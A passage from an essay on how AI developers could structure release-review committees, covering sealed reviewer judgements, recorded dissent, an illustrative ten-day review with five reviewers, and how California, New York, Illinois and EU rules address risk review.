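Meeting without the release lead lets reviewers voice doubts that they wouldn't raise in front of someone they will work with next week. Company boards hold such sessions too, though there is little proof so far that they help. Without her, reviewers may spend half an hour on a misunderstanding that she could have cleared up in a minute, so they should call her back to answer any new question before they decide. The session also fails if a reviewer manages the launch team or reports the conversation to it.

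### Recorded dissent and time to think

A reviewer who disagrees with the outcome should write a paragraph that neither the sponsor nor the chair can edit. It should go to the executive who decides and to the board, so that a divided committee can't appear unanimous. On Chinese boards, dissents mattered even when the dissenters were outvoted.

In formal proceedings under the *Administrative Procedure Act*, parties can object to a draft decision, and the record must show how the agency ruled on each objection. If a chief executive likewise had to answer every dissent in writing, dissents would be harder to overlook. The written answers would also protect a chief executive who had overruled a dissent for a good reason.

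If reviewers expect outsiders to read their dissents, some will write less frankly, as the Fed's experience suggests. Letting directors and auditors read the record, but not the public, may be a reasonable compromise. A sponsor can also prevent a dissent by offering a weak condition, such as the month off the internet. The record should therefore include the worry behind each condition and what result would show it had worked.

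All of these safeguards depend on reviewers having enough time. The review period should begin only when the file is complete, and managers should free reviewers from other work. OpenAI's one-week test of GPT-4o shows why a reviewer might need the power to delay a launch. But delay hurts the company and sometimes users, for instance if the new model fixes a dangerous fault in the old one.

A sponsor can use up protected time by adding 300 pages the night before the meeting, so substantial new evidence should extend the deadline. But an unlimited power to delay would give each reviewer a veto without having to give reasons. One option is to let each reviewer delay once, for up to five days, to get a named piece of evidence, and to let the executive decide on any longer delay.

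### Why approval rates prove little

A developer might try to show that its review works by publishing how often reviewers refuse proposals. Suppose two companies each put 100 proposals through review over several years, and 40 of the proposals at each company start with a serious flaw. Early advice fixes most of the flaws at one company and none at the other. If the review meeting at each company then refuses five flawed proposals and no sound ones, both companies will publish the same refusal rate.

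| | Company where advice repairs flaws | Company where it repairs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed at the start | 40 | 40 |
| Repaired before the meeting | 35 | 0 |
| Refused at the meeting | 5 | 5 |
| Approved | 95 | 95 |
| Approved with a serious flaw | 0 | 35 |

Both companies approve 95% of proposals, but more than a third of the proposals approved at the second have a serious flaw. A higher refusal rate wouldn't prove that a committee catches flawed proposals either. A committee that refused 20 sound proposals along with the five flawed ones would look strict but still approve 35 flawed ones.

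Counting the changes made before the meeting distinguishes the two companies, since one made 35 repairs and the other none. But the count is easy to inflate. Some changes are trivial, like the standard consent-form sentences that the Israeli military's ethics board often asked for, and a sponsor could leave a few obvious faults in a draft for advisers to find. So somebody outside the launch team should check whether each change altered the model, its safeguards or the conditions of use, and whether the team then repeated the relevant test.

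An outside assessor could also re-examine a random sample of approved proposals. If the assessor samples five of the second company's approved proposals, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 91%. The assessor would still have to recognise the flaw, and few developers make 95 major releases in any reasonable period.

### Measuring what changed reviewers' minds

Sealed judgements allow a more direct test if reviewers write them twice, once before any contact and once just before the meeting. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that a release is safe enough. Further evidence may raise or lower her estimate, but she should expect the new estimate to average 60%. If she expected the evidence to raise it, she should have started higher. Over many reviews, the second judgement of the same proposal should therefore be no higher on average than the first. If it is higher, the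 sponsor may be persuading reviewers without evidence or choosing which evidence they see. Or the reviewers may be starting out too pessimistic, which the company could check by looking at how the released models turned out.

Repairs complicate this, because a better proposal deserves a higher figure. Reviewers can solve this by judging both the original and the revised version the second time, much as METR published two reviews of the same Anthropic report. If a reviewer moves from 60% to 62% on the original and gives the revised version 85%, the repair explains most of the change. If she instead raises her figure for the original from 60% to 85%, she has changed her mind about an unchanged proposal.

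For each large shift, the reviewer says which new fact changed her mind, and the clerk can then check the contact log to see whether she received it. A sponsor could defeat this check by handing over a trivial document at every meeting. But if all reviewers get every document and only the one who met the sponsor changes her mind, the document probably wasn't what persuaded her. Specialists are an exception, because a result may mean more to the one person who understands it.

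Averages of this kind need a lot of data. A company with ten reviews a year and five reviewers would collect 50 pairs of judgements a year. If individual shifts typically vary by about 15 points and are independent of each other, chance alone would rarely produce an average rise of roughly four points. But reviewers who read the same file tend to shift in the same direction, so the company would probably need several years to detect a drift of that size.

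A company can get an answer sooner by running a practice review. It can prepare a realistic file with a serious fault planted in it, and see how many reviewers find the fault before and after talking to a persuasive sponsor. Reviewers should know that such exercises happen, and the file should never concern a model that is awaiting release. The exercise takes several days of expert time and tests only for the kinds of fault its authors thought of, but it has a known right answer, which real releases lack.

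### A ten-day review with five reviewers

The invented company could combine the safeguards in a review that lasts ten working days. The schedule and all the figures are illustrative.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the review | The release lead improves the proposal with advisers who have no vote. Reviewers publish a standard list of tests they expect. |
| 1 | The team closes the file, and a clerk sends it to all five reviewers. Any employee may add an objection. The release lead stops contacting reviewers. |
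| 1–3 | Reviewers read separately and seal their first judgements. |
| 4 | The clerk circulates their questions without names or figures. The most sceptical reviewer chooses the first extra test. |
| 5–7 | The release lead answers in writing to everyone. Reviewers may call her, and she logs each call within a day. |
| 8 | Reviewers judge the original and the revised version, and name the evidence that moved them. |
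| 9 | Nobody contacts a reviewer about the proposal unless the reviewer asks. |
| 10 | Reviewers share what they know, question the release lead, and then discuss and vote without her. Dissents go to the executive and the board. |

This time the engineer who thought the pathogen test was too easy adds a note on day 1, and the team runs a harder test. The security reviewer finds the gap in the monitoring, and the team extends the monitor. By day 8, the reviewers put the chance that the release is safe enough at:

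| Reviewer | Original, day 3 | Original, day 8 | Revised version, day 8 | Evidence the reviewer names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological risk | 70% | 60% | 75% | The engineer's note and the harder test |
| Security | 40% | 35% | 80% | The gap in the monitoring and its repair |
| Third | 50% | 45% | 60% | Records of the model on live websites |
| Fourth | 70% | 65% | 80% | The gap in the monitoring and its repair |
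| Fifth | 65% | 85% | 90% | None |

The fifth reviewer became much more confident in the original while everyone else was learning about its faults. A chair who looked only at averages would miss this, because the average for the original hardly changes, from 59% to 58%. When the chair asks about the change, the fifth reviewer recalls a lunch at which the release lead said the others were coming round. The lunch isn't in the log. The chair adds it, postpones the vote by a day and asks the fifth reviewer to go through the new evidence again.

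At the meeting, the third reviewer votes no. She explains in her dissent that keeping the model off the internet for a month would not fix the behaviour she saw on live websites. The executive approves the release but keeps the model offline until it passes a test, which the reviewer helped to specify, showing that the fault has been fixed.

If each of the five reviewers spends about five full days on the review, the company uses about 25 days of senior staff time. That is a lot of time, but little compared with the effort of training a frontier model. Smaller updates could get a shorter review, as long as someone other than the sponsor decides which updates count as small.

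The company also needs an emergency procedure. Withdrawing a model or tightening its safeguards shouldn't require a review, and any reviewer should be able to trigger either step. An urgent release is harder to handle, for example when attackers are exploiting a weakness in the current model that only an updated version closes. Two available reviewers, including whoever is usually the most sceptical, could read the evidence about the change, write separate judgements and advise the executive within 24 hours. The release lead would log her contacts the same day, as the FCC requires in its quiet period. The approval would cover only the urgent change and would expire after ten working days unless the full committee renewed it.

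A rival's launch would not count as an emergency. The board should receive a count of emergency approvals, because a sponsor who can't persuade the full committee will be tempted to claim an emergency.

### What the law requires

Four sets of rules deal with how large AI developers review risk. They cover what a company must publish in much more detail than how its reviewers reach a decision.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties and how they review risk assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively themselves. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a detailed description of the same subjects. Neither law specifies who the reviewers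 must be, so a company could apparently comply by stating that its head of product reviews every assessment alone.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the company publishes and must assess its internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff real power to carry them out. This assessment could reveal that a safety officer has no influence.

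However, the Illinois audit checks compliance, not whether a particular model was safe to release. The company also chooses and pays the auditor and can restrict note-taking. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year therefore has some of the same reasons to be agreeable as other outside assessors do.

The EU's rules come from the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Commission, this chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories must have independent outside evaluators test their models, unless they show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or can't find a qualified evaluator. ASIS International,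 an association of security professionals, notes that the code spreads responsibility for risk over five levels, from a supervisory board down to internal and external auditors, who are needed only "if available".

| Rules | Independence | Records |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No standard for reviewers | Material redacted from published documents, for five years |
| New York RAISE Act | No standard for reviewers | The same |
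| Illinois SB 315 | No financial ties with the auditor, and no pay that depends on the result | The same, plus the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed and five years more |
| EU code of practice | Independent outside evaluators, with two exemptions | Documentation of tests and safeguards, and of key decisions about risk |

California and Illinois also require an anonymous reporting channel for staff who believe that the company's activities pose a serious danger or break the law. Officers and directors must see these reports at least once a quarter, unless a report accuses them. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Such a channel is valuable, but a quarterly summary could reach officers and directors long after a ten-day review has ended.

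None of the four limits canvassing, requires reviewers to write separate judgements or guarantees that a reviewer's dissent will reach the board before a release. The state laws can be used to enforce such safeguards indirectly, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a fine. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and in New York and Illinois it rises to $3 million after the first violation. A company whose framework promised a contact log would therefore have to keep one, but the risk of a fine also gives its lawyers a reason to leave the promise out.

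New York's new oversight office can add reporting requirements, so it could ask how many release reviewers read the full file or disagreed with the outcome. An Illinois auditor could ask the same questions, but the law does not require the company to have recorded the answers.
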